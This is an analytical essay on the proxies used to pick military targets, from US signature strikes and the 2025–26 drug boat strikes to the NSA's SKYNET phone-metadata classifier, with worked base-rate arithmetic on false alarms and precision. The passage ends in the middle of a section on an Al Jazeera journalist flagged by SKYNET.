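# Proxy criteria for choosing military targets, from signature strikes to AI scoring systems

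## What does a targeting criterion measure, and what is it meant to find?

A targeting criterion is the rule by which an armed force decides which people or objects to consider for attack. When both sides wear uniforms, the rule for people is simple. The United States and Israel, however, have often fought groups whose members dress like civilians and live among them. Their forces have therefore relied on proxies, which are observable features that stand in for what they want to know. For example, they may treat a weapon on someone's shoulder as a sign of membership in an armed group, or a phone's movements as a sign that its user is a courier. Analysts judge some of these criteria while watching drone video, and software calculates others from the records of a whole population. Buildings raise the same difficulty because an observer outside cannot see what people do inside.

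On the night of August 5, 2009, a military helicopter fired on men loading a vehicle in the rural Zhari district, near the Afghan city of Kandahar, killing five. The district police chief said the dead were farmers putting cucumbers into a taxi, while a US spokeswoman said they were militants putting explosives into a van, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Afghan police claim US airstrike killed five farmers*. The military promised to review the helicopter's footage, according to CBC's *Five Afghan farmers killed by air strike of Western forces* (2009). The district governor went to the scene and saw no ammunition, according to The Siasat Daily's *US-led blitz kills famers in Afghanistan*.

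The two sides agreed on roughly what a camera could show: men, a vehicle, a load, the middle of the night. They disagreed about the cargo, which was the deciding fact. Officials in Washington had the same worry about the CIA's criteria in Pakistan. In *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*, Becker and Shane (2012) report skeptics saying that men loading a truck with fertilizer could be bombmakers but might also be farmers.

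### From purpose to strike

Several steps lie between what a commander wants and a weapon strike, and something can be lost at each. Suppose a commander wants to stop roadside bombs on a highway. That purpose is the commander's intent.

The law permits attacks only on certain categories of people, so the staff turn their goal of a safe road into a target category, members of the group that lays the bombs. Killing members is only a means to that goal and may work against it, since even a lawful strike may lead a village to support the bombers. The staff then need a criterion for identifying members, such as men who load heavy objects into vehicles at night within a kilometer of the highway. This criterion includes farmers who move their crops in the cool hours and misses a bomber who works by day. It also refers to heavy objects, but the force has only a sensor's record of them, perhaps a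 gray shape in an infrared image, and an analyst can mistake a crate of vegetables for a crate of shells.

If the force is screening thousands of people, software may combine several such features into a score, a single number for each person. Three weak signs can produce the same score as one strong sign, and whoever reads the score cannot tell which it was. Someone also has to set a threshold, the score above which the system proposes a person as a target. They may set it for reasons that have little to do with the highway, such as how many targets the air force can handle in a day. A human then approves or rejects the proposal, often with less evidence than the software used. By the time the force attacks, the man in the file may have lent his van to his brother.

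Not every strike passes through all eight links (intent, legal category, criterion, observable feature, score, threshold, approval, attack). For example, a helicopter crew that fires on what it sees doesn't use a score. But the losses add up across the links that are present, and a strike can satisfy each step as written and still do nothing to further the original aim for the road.

### Why intent does not reduce to a rule

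The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), its manual on how commanders direct their forces, defines commander's intent as "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the end state the commander wants. It is meant to let subordinates achieve the desired result without further orders, even when the operation does not go as planned. Soldiers two levels down should find it easy to remember, and it is probably too long if it runs past a brief paragraph.

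The manual pairs intent with a duty it calls disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow their orders until they realize the orders no longer suit the situation. The U.S. Army then requires them to depart from those orders, within the limits of the intent, and to report when they can.

Army doctrine is built on the view that even a careful staff could not write the intent out in full as a rule and so remove the need for judgment, because "no plan can account for every possibility." The Army's manual traces this approach to command to the nineteenth-century Prussian army and quotes an early American version from the Army's field regulations of 1905. Under those regulations, an order that subordinates would carry out in circumstances its author "cannot completely forecast" should stress the object and leave the means open. Intent guides subordinates in situations that the author of a rule did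 not foresee, but only if they know what the operation is for.

Adding exceptions helps less than one might hope. The staff in the invented case could exempt vehicles that carry produce, but then they would need a way to recognize produce from the air, which is the original problem. Written orders also leave out much of what is intended, such as sparing the cucumber farmers, because officers who have trained together take it for granted.

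Military doctrine relies on the judgment of the people carrying out orders to correct bad ones. That judgment is missing when people or machines apply a criterion mechanically. For example, a crew ordered to stop bomb-laying can hold its fire if it notices that a taxi is being loaded with cucumbers, but a filter that lists vehicles loaded at night will include that taxi.

The manual describes how command ought to work, and any given unit may not work that way. A commander may also want to target broadly, in which case a broad criterion carries out that intent faithfully. Either way, under the same doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the authority they delegate, presumably including authority they delegate to a formula.

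### Whom and what the law allows a force to attack

Under the basic duty of distinction, parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against combatants and other military objectives. According to *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025), this duty applies both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. Article 48 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I, sets out the duty. Israel has not signed the protocol, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. The United States still accepts the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

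The first ground for attacking a person is membership in an organized armed group. In a conflict with such a group, Gaggioli (2018) explains, a force may generally target people because they belong to it, without proving that they are taking part in the fighting. It is hard to establish which groups count and who belongs to them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defines a member narrowly as someone with a "continuous combat function", meaning a person whose lasting role is to prepare, carry out or command the group's hostilities. Members lose their protection from attack for as long as their membership lasts, including when they are at home or asleep.

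American lawyers use a looser formula. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), people are liable to attack when they are "sufficiently associated" with armed forces or armed groups. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the two approaches at length. A man who cooks for the group and obeys its commanders has no combat function, but he may well seem sufficiently associated with it. The target category is therefore in dispute, and a criterion that fits the looser version perfectly will include people the narrower one excludes.

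Civilians outside any group can also lose their protection, but only while they take a direct part in hostilities. According to Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities*, the first two of the ICRC's three tests are that the act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm and must cause it directly, in one step. The third is that the act must support one side against the other. Preparing a specific attack counts, as does traveling to it and back, so loading explosives for tonight's ambush would probably qualify. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) grew partly out of the old question of whether a person can be a protected farmer by day and a lawful target at night. This question matters for proxies because the answer can change between one observation of a man and the next.

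A separate test applies to objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by nature, and a mountain pass may qualify by location. Purpose means intended future use, while use means current use, as when fighters run a command post from a family house. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected objects and property* defines all other objects as civilian. *Military objectives*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber-defense research center in Estonia, quotes a 2016 speech in which the US State Department's legal adviser described this definition of a military objective as customary law.

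Article 57 of the protocol also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions, in their choice of weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires them to presume that the person is. A match with a targeting criterion can supply evidence for verification, but whether the match is enough to verify the target depends on how good that evidence is.

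### Which proxy, how strong, how checked

None of these categories can be observed directly. Membership is a relation between a person and an organization, a combat function is something a person does over months, and the purpose of a building is a plan in somebody's head. An observer has to infer them from signs. The Department of Defense's manual lists signs of membership that include rank and identity documents but also behavior, such as following the group's directions or traveling along certain clandestine routes. Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group* objects that this approach is too broad and exposes to attack people with only weak links to the fighting. American officials have described similar signs to reporters. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected several, including possession of explosives, travel in or out of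 a known al-Qaeda compound, and large groups of armed men.

An informant's word is a proxy, and so is a confession. Even a uniform is a proxy, though a very good one, because armies issue uniforms so that others can recognize their members. Armies that stopped using proxies would therefore have to stop attacking. But they can choose which proxies to use, how strong those proxies must be, and how to check the results.

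Strength is a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easy to get wrong by intuition. Suppose a force screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, and its criterion sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole population who are fighters, 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. The miss rate is the share of fighters the criterion fails to flag, 2 in 20, or 10 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of non-fighters it flags, 49 in 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are fighters, 18 in 67, or about 27 percent.

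So a criterion that sorts 949 of 1,000 people correctly produces a list on which nearly three in four names are wrong. An official could truthfully call it 95 percent accurate, although a criterion that flagged nobody would be 98 percent accurate. Most of the names are wrong because the base rate is low, so a small share of the many non-fighters outnumbers a large share of the few fighters. If 200 of the 1,000 were fighters, the same miss and false alarm rates would put 180 fighters and 40 others on the list, a precision of about 82 percent. With only 20 fighters, the criterion could flag at most two of the 980 others for 90 percent of the names to be right.

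The strength of a proxy is how much more often it turns up among fighters than among everyone else. In the table, the proxy flags 90 percent of fighters and 5 percent of everyone else, a ratio of 18. The odds that a random person in this population is a fighter start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies them by 18, giving 18 to 49, which is the same 27 percent as before. In a district where most men own rifles, a rifle has a ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the odds.

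Checking for a second sign of equal strength, independent of the first, raises the odds to 324 to 49, a probability of about 87 percent. If the second sign mostly follows from the first (men who load trucks at night also tend to drive them at night), the odds barely change, however much evidence it adds to the file. Filling in the table's rows requires knowing who the fighters are, and a force that knew that would not need the criterion. In the field, the rates are therefore estimates, and their accuracy depends on the sample of known cases behind them.

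### Software that proposes and weapons that choose

A person or a machine can apply a criterion. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, finds a target and attacks without anyone approving that particular attack. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue for distinguishing between such systems in debate, since a criticism of one kind does not always apply to another. The objection that no human made the decision applies to autonomous weapons, while the concern with decision support is the information the person had. A weak proxy is a defect in both, since the 49 wrong names in the table are wrong whether a person or a machine acts on them.

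Wood and colleagues trace decision support systems back to the 1970s. Early ones ran on decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions that experts wrote by hand. Some current products keep part of that design. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, advertises a platform called MetaConstellation that alerts users when conditions they have defined are met. An officer can read such a rule and object to it. With machine learning, developers show the system many examples and it extracts a pattern from them, so nobody writes the criterion down. The criterion is whatever the people labeled "fighter" in the training data had in common, which may be their role in the group or the road they lived on.

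## How did signature strikes select people whose names were unknown?

A signature strike targets people for their behavior or characteristics when the attacker doesn't know who they are. A personality strike targets a named individual, such as Anwar al-Awlaki, the American-born cleric the United States killed in Yemen in 2011. For signature strikes, CIA analysts looked for signs of militancy in drone video, and officials decided whether the people matched those signs closely enough to fire on them.

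### How the practice grew

In *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, Zenko traces the practice in Pakistan to early 2008, when the Bush administration stopped requiring operators to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking. They could now attack a convoy that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, for example, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. President Bush relaxed the requirements again that summer. An unnamed official called the result a "reasonable man" standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

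According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, Barack Obama did not at first understand the program he had inherited, and the CIA's deputy director had to explain that the agency could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity but didn't necessarily know who they were. "That's not good enough for me," Obama replied. He still let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he authorized the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command to carry them out in Yemen. The CIA meanwhile replaced the term "signature strike," which had become pejorative, with "terrorist attack disruption strike."

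Zenko traces the practice even further back, to November 2002, when a CIA drone destroyed a car in Yemen carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner of the bombing of the USS Cole. The strike fits the description poorly, since an analyst had recognized al-Harithi's voice on an intercepted call from the car. But the CIA did not know who the five other passengers were, and one turned out to be an American citizen. Being men in that car was enough to make them targets. The women of the party had taken a second vehicle, and an unnamed official said, "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired."

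Serving officials defended only attacks on identified people. The State Department's legal adviser, the Pentagon's general counsel and the attorney general all spoke of senior leaders or known individuals. When asked about signature strikes in April 2012, John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said he had been speaking "specifically about targeted strikes against individuals who are involved." Most of what the public knows about the criteria therefore comes from anonymous officials. They also claimed that the criteria had become tighter under Obama, which nobody outside the government could check.

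### The reported signatures

The table below draws on ProPublica's collection for Pakistan. It lists the main signatures, who described them, what each feature presumably indicated, and who else might have shown it.

| Reported signature | What it stands for | Who else would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy resembling that of a leader on the run (unnamed officials, 2008) | A leader and his guards | A tribal elder, a rich family, a wedding party |
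| Training compound (diplomatic cable, 2009; unnamed officials, 2010 and 2011) | Recruits of an armed group | Recruits of a village militia or the police |
| Strangers assembling a car bomb (unnamed officials, 2010) | An attack in preparation | Hardly anyone, unless the analyst has misread a car repair |
| Consorting with known militants (unnamed official, 2011) | Membership | Relatives, drivers, shopkeepers, mediators |
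| Armed men in trucks heading for the Afghan border (unnamed officials, 2012; Dennis Blair, 2013) | Fighters on their way to the war | Armed tribesmen, smugglers, guards |
| "A male between the ages of 20 and 40" (Cameron Munter, 2012) | Ability to fight | Every other man of that age |

Of these speakers, only Blair and Munter gave their names, and both had left their posts, Blair as director of national intelligence and Munter as ambassador to Pakistan. Munter was complaining about how loose the practice had become, not quoting a rule.

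Some signatures are much stronger evidence than others. People rarely assemble a car bomb for innocent reasons, so that signature is strong if the analyst has read the picture correctly. Age and sex are weak evidence. Suppose one resident in 50 is a fighter, and all the fighters are men between 20 and 40, as are 15 percent of the other residents. A man in that age range then has about a 12 percent chance of being a fighter, compared with 2 percent for a resident chosen at random. Once analysts are looking only at men of that age, they can't use age and sex to narrow the group further.

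Becker and Shane reported in 2012 that State Department officials had complained to the White House that the CIA's criteria were too lax. A senior official told them the joke was that when the CIA saw "three guys doing jumping jacks," it thought it had found a terrorist training camp. Recruits in camps exercise, but so do many other people. Whether the joke was fair depends on what else the analysts had seen. Officials told reporters that they relied on days of drone surveillance and on other sources. A week of weapons practice and posted sentries at a compound would be far better evidence than three men exercising.

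The category of military-age male is older than drones. Zenko quotes the memoir of Colin Powell, who served in Vietnam before he became secretary of state. When a helicopter crew there spotted a peasant who looked remotely suspicious, the pilot would circle and fire in front of him. If the man moved, the crew judged him hostile and fired at him. But the first shots could also make a frightened farmer move. The category reappeared under Obama in US casualty counts, which reportedly treated military-age men killed in a strike zone as combatants.

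Officials described stricter criteria for Yemen, based on clear signs that an al-Qaeda leader was present or that people were plotting against Americans, such as a truck fitted out to attack the embassy in Sanaa. Foot soldiers fighting the Yemeni government were not supposed to be targeted. Experts told ProPublica that some strikes nevertheless seemed to have been aimed at local militants.

### Which signatures the law allows

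In the most detailed legal analysis of signature strikes, *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2013) rejected both the claim that all such strikes are unlawful and the claim that all are lawful. In a lecture summarized by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he set out two tests that a strike has to pass. First, the signature must be legally adequate, meaning that someone who really shows the behavior is a lawful target. Even perfect video of the behavior can't make up for a signature that fails this test. Second, the evidence must be adequate to establish that this particular person showed the behavior, however sound the signature is.

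Heller found two signatures legally adequate. The first is transporting weapons, which makes unknown people lawful targets, though merely being armed does not, since nearly all men in Yemen are. The second is being in a known al-Qaeda compound, but a compound used mainly for civilian purposes may be attacked only while it is in military use. Both findings depend on details that a camera several kilometers up may not resolve, such as whether a truck is taking rifles to a front or carrying men who own rifles.

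Heller argues that three signatures can never justify a strike: being a military-age man in an area of known terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and traveling by truck in a group of armed men through territory al-Qaeda controls. None of these features establishes that a person has joined an armed group or is taking part in the fighting, so better video would not help. Heller's list overlaps heavily with the signatures officials had described to reporters.

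Whether "facilitating" terrorist activity is an adequate signature depends on what the United States means by the term. It is adequate if it covers guiding an armed group, gathering military intelligence in enemy territory or supplying ammunition during hostilities, but not if it covers recruitment, propaganda, financing, or giving fighters food and lodging, which help sustain a war without being part of the fighting. Outsiders could not tell which meaning the government used, because it kept its signatures and evidence secret.

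Heller argued that even with an adequate signature, analysts need evidence that a person fits it. To confirm that a man belongs to an armed group, they have to follow him over time and draw on intercepted communications and informants. But signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, who seldom justify that effort, in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where informants and intercepts were scarce. Heller doubted that the United States demanded enough evidence to overcome the presumption that a person is a civilian.

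All this assumes that the laws of war apply. The US government held that they governed every signature strike, while Heller argued that human rights law, which bans arbitrary killing, applies instead outside an armed conflict. Most of the strikes that are lawful under the laws of war would be unlawful under human rights law.

### The case for striking without a name

Objections to signature strikes have to rest on weak signatures, because anonymity by itself is not a good objection. Soldiers, such as an artillery crew shelling a trench, have rarely known the names of the people they fire on. If members of an armed group are lawful targets because of their membership, knowing their names doesn't strengthen the legal case for attacking them. Someone who attacks a real training camp has hit a military target whether or not anyone can identify the recruits.

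Defenders could also point to a US official's disclosure in 2011 that signature strikes had killed "twice as many 'wanted terrorists'" as personality strikes. Heller quotes the official in his abstract, posted on Opinio Juris as *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*. The claim is plausible, since wanted men hide their identities and surround themselves with followers. An attack on an anonymous group may therefore kill a leader nobody had recognized.

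However, the figure compares totals, and Heller says signature strikes were the vast majority. If they were four-fifths of all strikes, they killed twice as many wanted men as other strikes in total, but half as many per strike. The claim also leaves out everyone else who died. Reuters reported in 2010 that only 8 percent of some 500 "militants" killed by drones since 2008, or about 40 people, were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organizers. Officials replied that low-ranking men can be essential to an organization, and that the CIA chose people whose "actions over time have made it obvious that they are a threat." If so, many of the other 460 were lawful targets too, but nobody has published the evidence needed to determine whether they were.

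### How sure an operator had to be

Presidents have also regulated how certain operators must be before they fire, at least outside what the US government calls areas of active hostilities. The Obama White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), released in redacted form in August 2016, generally required "near certainty" that the lawful target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Agencies had to use all reasonably available resources to learn the target's identity. The target also had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.

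Obama continued to allow strikes that did not require a named target. His guidance contained a separate procedure for approving terrorist targets "other than identified" high-value terrorists. The unredacted examples are vehicle bombs and explosives stores, and the redactions hide how far the procedure also covered unidentified men.

How strict the near-certainty standard was depended on the guidance's definition of a non-combatant, which excluded anyone who was lawfully targetable. Analysts who had mistaken a group of farmers for fighters could therefore be nearly certain that no non-combatants would die. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* identifies a related gap. The guidance set a standard for whether the target was present, but left to lower-level military rules how sure officials must be that someone was a terrorist target. Finding a named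 leader may be the hard part of targeting him, but when men are known only by their behavior, the main difficulty is establishing whether they are targets at all. The article also offers a stricter reading, under which a commander who is unsure whether the target is a fighter cannot be nearly certain of sparing civilians.

Neither "near certainty" nor "reasonable certainty" corresponds to a percentage. "Near certainty" had no settled military meaning, while US forces had long used "reasonable certainty" to define positive identification of a target. Just Security treats reasonable certainty as a sliding scale, on which a senior commander with weeks to decide and plenty of intelligence must be much surer than a soldier under fire.

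Donald Trump loosened the system in 2017. His administration first declared three parts of Yemen areas of active hostilities, which removed Obama's restrictions there, according to Just Security's *Targeting Yemen and the Repeal of Obama Constraints*. It then issued the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), which still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed but allowed variations. Under this policy, agencies' proposals "need not distinguish" high-value terrorists from other targets. Censors blacked out how certain operators had to be that the target was present, but the standard had reportedly dropped to reasonable certainty, according to Human Rights Watch (2017). The policy also let operators kill people for belonging to an enemy force, without showing that they posed an individual threat, according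 to Savage of The New York Times.

The Biden administration later reviewed how the Trump administration had used the exceptions. According to a Times report quoted by Common Dreams (2021), the rules in some countries had kept the requirement of near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but accepted reasonable certainty for civilian adult men. The category of military-age male had thus become part of the rules meant to protect civilians, and operators could take less care to avoid killing civilians who were adult men.

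Joe Biden's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, issued in October 2022, required the president to approve targets by name. Operators needed near certainty that the person belonged to an approved group, which closed the gap in the 2013 text, and near certainty that non-combatants would be safe. An agency needed a special variance to strike anyone other than an approved individual. This amounted to a ban on signature strikes, according to The New York Times' *Biden Rules Tighten Limits on Drone Strikes* (2023). The ban didn't apply to Iraq and Syria or to strikes in defense of partner forces, and most recent American drone strikes had been in defense of partner forces in Somalia.

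In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets and approve strikes. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* revealed the directive, and Hegseth confirmed the report. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that commanders had found the old approval process too slow for fleeting targets. A senior defense official acknowledged to CBS News that the change increased the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. The Pentagon did not publish the directive's certainty standard, if it has one.

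### Boats in place of trucks

On September 2, 2025, American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean with 11 people aboard. It was the first attack in a campaign against alleged drug smugglers there and in the eastern Pacific. By December 1, 2026, the campaign had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). A strike the day before had killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

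Pentagon officials told lawmakers in October 2025 that they did not know the identities of everyone they had killed. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, said in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing* (2025) that the officials "do not need to positively identify individuals on the vessels" and needed only a connection to a designated terrorist organization or an affiliate. Government sources told The Intercept (2025) that the affiliate label was "quite broad." Jacobs added that the officials could not hold or try survivors of one attack because the evidence was too weak. Officials who spoke to the outlet suggested another motive was concern that a trial might expose secret sources.

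Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed lawmakers the following week. They too acknowledged that forces often did not know who was aboard, and described intelligence linking the vessels to drugs, according to CNN reporting cited by Latin Times. But after the briefing, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, called the intelligence "exquisite" and said the United States knew who had been on the boats "almost to a person," according to KSL's *Rubio, Hegseth brief lawmakers on boat strikes after congressional frustration*.

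Accounts of the first boat strike also conflict. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the mission, has insisted that the government identified all 11 people beforehand. Sources told The Intercept that the government knew some of them only by a nom de guerre, according to Techdirt's *Military Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Murdered Human Trafficking Victims*. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said after watching the classified video that the people aboard were "almost certainly running drugs," but he disputed that officials knew who all of them were, CT Mirror reported.

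Even if a boat is a good sign of smuggling, it can be a poor sign of what each person aboard is doing. The first boat strike killed 11 people, a large crew for a drug run, while almost every other strike killed between one and four. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (The Intercept, June 2026) reported that a senior official conceded the first boat may have carried victims of human trafficking. Drugs generally travel from Venezuela toward Trinidad and Tobago, but two men killed in another attack had gone to Trinidad and Tobago to work and were on a boat bound for Venezuela, Common Dreams reported, citing The Guardian.

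Commentators disagree about whether the drug boat attacks are signature strikes. The New York Times compared them to Obama-era strikes because officials in both campaigns acted on patterns without knowing the targets' identities, according to torre.news' summary in *Trump's 'drug boat' attacks mirror controversial Obama-era tactic*. Brenner Fissell, a law professor, told The Washington Times (2025) that the only difference was that Obama had some authority from Congress. A contributor to Lawfare called the boat attacks unprecedented, though built on the legal abuses of earlier administrations. Opinio Juris' *Drug Boats, Drone Strikes and the Dangers of Avoiding Mirrors* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that Obama's more careful review process did not make the underlying legal claims any stronger.

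The boat strikes can reasonably be called signature strikes, since officials attack people for a feature of their boat without needing to know who they are. The larger difference is the legal status of the targets. An al-Qaeda fighter in a real armed conflict is a lawful target, so a strong enough signature could in principle justify attacking him. The Trump administration claims to be in such a conflict with the cartels. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Intercept that no such conflict exists and that the people on the boats are civilians entitled to due process. If Harrison is right, the military may not attack them even if its signature identifies smugglers without error.

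## How well can phone records pick out a militant?

Phone records cover almost everyone who carries a phone, whereas the CIA could apply its signatures only where a drone was overhead and an analyst was watching. In June 2012 researchers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, presented SKYNET, a program for searching the metadata of about 55 million phones in Pakistan for people who behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them. The error rates in the slides make it possible to work through the arithmetic of false alarms and base rates for a real system.

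### What counted as behaving like a courier

The Intercept noted that the CIA had located Osama bin Laden by tracking a courier, partly through phone calling patterns. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) examined whether a handful of known couriers' phones could be used to find others that "behave similarly." The method compared how phones behaved instead of tracing calls outward from known suspects, so someone who had never spoken to a suspect could still score highly. It counted "selectors," identifiers such as a phone number or SIM card, so a person with two SIM cards could appear twice. The 55 million were all the selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan.

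For each phone the researchers calculated 80 features, numbers that summarized its user's pattern of life, social network and travel. One feature was the number of different cell towers the phone had connected to, which tended to be higher for couriers because they traveled more than most people. Another was the average number of incoming calls per day. A second set of slides, reproduced in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists behaviors that interested analysts:

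- trips from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back within a month
- low use of the phone, or incoming calls only
- frequent changes of SIM card or handset
- frequent powering down
- overnight trips and visits to airports

Plenty of innocent people do each of these things. The researchers hoped that the combination would be rare.

### Seven phones against 100,000

The researchers had seven couriers' phones to learn from. They trained the program on six and checked how the seventh scored against ordinary phones, repeating this until each of the seven had been left out once. Testing the program on phones it had been trained on would have revealed little about its ability to find other couriers. For the ordinary phones, they drew 100,000 at random from Pakistan and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

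Their simplest detector averaged the known couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close its features were to that average. It did badly. When the threshold was set to catch half of the hidden couriers, the detector also flagged 20 percent of the ordinary phones, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. When it used only features of outgoing communications, it flagged 43 percent.

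They then tried a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. The program itself chooses each tree's questions, such as whether a phone used more than 30 towers in a week, by finding which ones best separate the couriers in its examples from everyone else. Quirks in those examples easily distort a single tree, so the program grows many trees, each from a different random portion of the data. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

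The random forest had a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent when it missed half of the people it was meant to find. In their heading, the researchers described the false alarm rates as very low "if we're allowed to miss half of them."

To get more examples, the researchers searched a database of intelligence reports for the word "courier" together with an office code, extracted the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these phones to the training data cut the false alarm rate to 0.008 percent. But a number in such a report may belong to a courier's cousin rather than a courier. The researchers also chose the extra phones partly for their travel patterns, then used them to train the program to recognize how couriers travel.

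The researchers then scored all 55 million phones. Of the 500 highest-scoring, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, compared with an expected 0.64 in a random 500. That is 33 times better than chance, so the program had certainly found something, and the researchers concluded that they were on the right track. But the NSA monitored people for many reasons. If the 0.64 was calculated over the same 55 million phones, the agency was monitoring about 70,000 of them, surely far more than al-Qaeda had couriers. The Intercept reported that the part of the list visible on the slides includes supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist." The other 479 phones might have been discoveries or mistakes.

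### From error rates to a list of phones

Among 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent produces 99,000 false alarms, and even the better rate of 0.008 percent produces 4,400. Precision also depends on the number of couriers, which nobody knew. The table below assumes that each courier had one phone and that the program found half the couriers, first for a total of 1,000 couriers and then for 100.

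| | At 0.18% false alarms | At 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phones flagged | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Precision with 1,000 couriers (500 found) | 0.5% | 10% |
| Precision with 100 couriers (50 found) | 0.05% | 1.1% |

In the best of these cases, nine in ten flagged phones belong to someone who isn't a courier, and in the worst, 1,999 in 2,000 do. These errors come from the rarity of couriers rather than a weak program. At the lower false alarm rate, SKYNET is 6,250 times as likely to flag a courier's phone as anyone else's, but if there are 1,000 couriers, only one phone in 55,000 belongs to one. The invented criterion for fighters discussed earlier had a ratio of only 18, yet it reached a precision of 27 percent because one person in 50 was a fighter. To make even half of SKYNET's flags correct, the researchers would have needed to cut the false alarm rate by another factor of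 nine without missing any more couriers.

These figures also depend on the researchers' error rates being correct. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to human rights abuses, thought the test could not support those rates. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that Ball told Ars Technica that seven couriers were far too few, and that the assessment was worthless if the NSA had tested the program on the same records it trained on. Ball's verdict was "bad science." Ball was milder in comments to SC Magazine, calling the random forest a good algorithm but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

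The small numbers alone make both error rates uncertain. With seven phones, each one missed adds 14 percentage points to the miss rate. If the program found four of the seven, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of couriers it would find in general runs from about 18 to 90 percent. The 0.008 percent false alarm rate is eight phones in 100,000. Given sampling error alone, the true number of false alarms nationwide could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

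The researchers also reported a "mean reciprocal rank" of about 1/10 for the hidden couriers. This is the average of one divided by each courier's rank, so a single highly ranked courier can raise it a lot, and it doesn't mean that a typical courier came tenth. After the researchers added the phones from intelligence reports, the figure was 1/14. One courier ranked second and six ranked in the thousands would produce that result.

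Ball's complaint about reused records matters because a random forest can come close to memorizing its examples. It would then flag very few of the 100,000 ordinary phones but do worse on phones it wasn't trained on. The slides don't make clear whether the researchers kept training and test phones apart. The 21 monitored phones are better evidence on this point, since nearly all of the 55 million phones were new to the program.

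The seven known couriers may not have been representative. The NSA knew of them because somebody had identified them, and they may have shared a route, an employer or a careless habit that led to their discovery. Hiding one courier and finding him using the other six shows that the program can find more couriers of that kind, but it does not test whether the program can find couriers who work differently. Adding more random phones would not have fixed this. Assuming that all 100,000 random phones were innocent did much less harm, because if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the sample would contain about two.

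### Why a reporter scored like a courier

The researchers illustrated their results with the highest-scoring phone that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore. They noted that it probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. Their slide listed Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and also said that he "works for Al Jazeera."

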